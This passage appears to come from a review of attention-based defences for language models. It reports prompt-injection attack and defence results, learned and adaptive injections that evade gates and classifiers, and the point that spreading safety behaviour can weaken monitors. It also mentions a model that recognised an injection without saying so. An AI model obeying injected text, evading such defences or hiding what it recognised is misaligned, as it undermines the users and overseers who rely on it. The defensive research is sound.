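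The first two rows of the table show the strongest attacker's success rate in a test where another language model learned to write injections against a particular target. The other rows are for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Measure | No defence | SecAlign | Heads of Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned attacks that succeed, GPT-OSS-20B | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| Learned attacks that succeed, Llama-3.3-70B | 99% | 82% | 1% |
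| Fixed attacks that succeed, AgentDojo | 23.1% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Tasks completed without attacks, AgentDojo | 53.7% | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| Tasks completed without attacks, AgentDyn | 33.7% | 41.7% | 18.3% |
| Accuracy on MMLU-Pro with five worked examples | 56.3% | 16.1% | 54.8% |

These are the best results for redirecting attention under adversarial pressure, but the danger may be greater than the learned attacks indicate. The attacker trained against the gated GPT-OSS-20B succeeded only 3.2% of the time during training, so it had few successes to learn from. An attacker trained against SecAlign succeeded against the gates 10% of the time, compared with 3% for the attacker trained against them. A stronger training method might therefore find attacks that this one missed.

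Shilov and colleagues also tested an attack with full access to the model's internals. Against the model with gates, the attack needed about three times as much computation to succeed on half the examples as it did against the undefended model or SecAlign. The gates therefore make such attacks harder but don't prevent them.

The gates preserved general abilities better than SecAlign did. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the Llama model fine-tuned with SecAlign often answered one of the worked examples instead of the question. Shilov and colleagues suspect that this fine-tuning taught the model accidental features of the narrow set of training examples, which the gates have less capacity to learn.

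But the gates nearly halved the number of tasks that Llama completed on AgentDyn. Some legitimate tasks, such as installing software from a web page, require the model to follow instructions in untrusted text. Gupta and Tembey cite AgentDyn as a benchmark on which defences can block such helpful instructions, which is a plausible reason for the fall.

A second side effect concerns recognition. When GPT-OSS-20B had to summarise emails and report any injected instructions, it reported 11.0% of them without the gates and 3.1% with them. Most gates reduce attention to untrusted text, while a minority increase it. Shilov and colleagues tested the two groups separately:

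| Active gates | Injections reported | Injections obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0% | 0.86% |
| Only those that reduce attention to untrusted text | 3.6% | 0.31% |
| Only those that increase it | 28.2% | 0.32% |
| All | 3.1% | 0.37% |

Recognising an attack evidently requires some heads to attend to text that other heads should ignore. Obedience rates are too low to show which group of gates protects better. An operator combining the gates with a detector like Attention Tracker would also have to refit the detector, because the gates change the attention it measures.

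### Attention interventions against visual hallucination

Vision-language models sometimes describe objects that aren't in the picture. One suspected cause is that they attend too little to the image and rely too much on which words usually follow in text. *Not All Tokens and Heads Are Equally Important* (Tang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) identifies three problematic patterns: attention to uninformative parts of the image, overreliance on the previous word, and excessive attention to the system prompt. Its method, VisFlow, requires no training. It increases attention to important parts of the image and reduces reliance on the previous word and the system prompt in specific attention heads.

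*CAI* (2025) starts from heads that respond strongly when a user asks for a caption. It calculates how these heads' outputs shift with such a request, and adds that shift when the model answers other questions:

new output = original output + α × stored shift

Here α sets the strength. The method is meant to correct insufficient attention to the image, but this step changes the chosen heads' outputs without changing their attention weights. Any effect on attention occurs in later layers.

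Intervening constantly can interfere with words that don't depend on the image. *See Only When Needed* (2026) proposes a method that acts only when the model needs visual information, for the same reason that SpotLight doesn't change attention that is already adequate.

A model can hallucinate fewer objects by mentioning fewer objects overall or by answering "no" more often when asked whether something is present, so a drop in hallucinations is not enough to show that such a method works. A fair test would also count the real objects the model leaves out and compare the intervention with a prompt that tells the model to describe only what it can see. The object localisation experiments give another reason for caution, since removing heads chosen for naming objects also damaged the model's ability to locate them.

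### Disabling parts and spreading safety behaviour

Some safety behaviour depends on a small number of attention heads, which makes it fragile.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) proposes applying dropout to whole attention heads during safety training, so that the model learns to spread safe behaviour across heads rather than rely on a particular few. The paper reports that this made models more robust without reducing their general abilities.

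Redundancy is useful here because the developer wants the behaviour to survive damage. It is a disadvantage when the goal is to remove a behaviour by switching off a part, since other components may preserve it. Spreading safety behaviour across many heads could also make it harder to monitor, because a detector that reads only a few heads would capture less of the mechanism. One level of modularity is therefore unlikely to suit every safety purpose.

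### From research models to deployed systems

The detection and gating experiments use fixed model weights, so they don't show whether the chosen heads or learned gates still work after fine-tuning. Even without fine-tuning, the useful heads differed between AgentDojo and other benchmarks. An operator should therefore repeat the full evaluation, including the tests on harmless inputs, after each model update.

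The results seem to depend more on the type of attack and the format of the prompt than on model size. Attention Tracker ranked attacks perfectly at every size Qin and colleagues tested, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, but did much worse in Gupta and Tembey's tests of models with 26 and 35 billion. The gates worked in models with 20 and 70 billion parameters, but both models are smaller and less capable than the leading commercial systems.

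An attacker who knows about a detector tests it harder than a new benchmark does. Jia and colleagues optimised injections to both control the model and evade their classifier. The classifier missed slightly more of these injections, but they were much less effective at controlling the model. The search ran for only 50 steps per example, so it gives limited information about how the classifier would perform against a determined attacker. Gupta and Tembey adapted attacks to the models' responses but did not give the attacker the detectors' scores.

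These methods need access to a model's internals. Hung and colleagues note that usually only the developer has that access for closed models. Heads of Security studies open-weight models, and its results don't show that any company uses attention gates for security in a commercial product.

Gupta and Tembey describe an example from Anthropic in which a method for reading concepts, rather than attention, from the residual stream showed that Claude Opus 4.5 had recognised a prompt injection without mentioning it in its answer. When Gupta and Tembey tested their adaptation of the method on Gemma, it was close to chance at detecting successful attacks, with an AUROC of 0.519.
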